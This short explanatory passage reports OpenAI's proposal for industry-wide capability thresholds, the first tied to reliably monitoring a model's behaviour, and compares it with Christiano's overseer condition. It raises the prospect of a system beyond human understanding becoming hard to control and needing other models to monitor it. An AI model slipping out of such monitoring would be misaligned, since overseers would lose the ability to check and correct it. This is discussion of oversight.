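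On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on capability thresholds, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is close to Christiano's condition that the overseer be capable enough for the model in training, but developers would have to establish it again at each threshold instead of deriving it from the previous one. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. People could not monitor such a system without help from other models, which they would first need a reason to trust.
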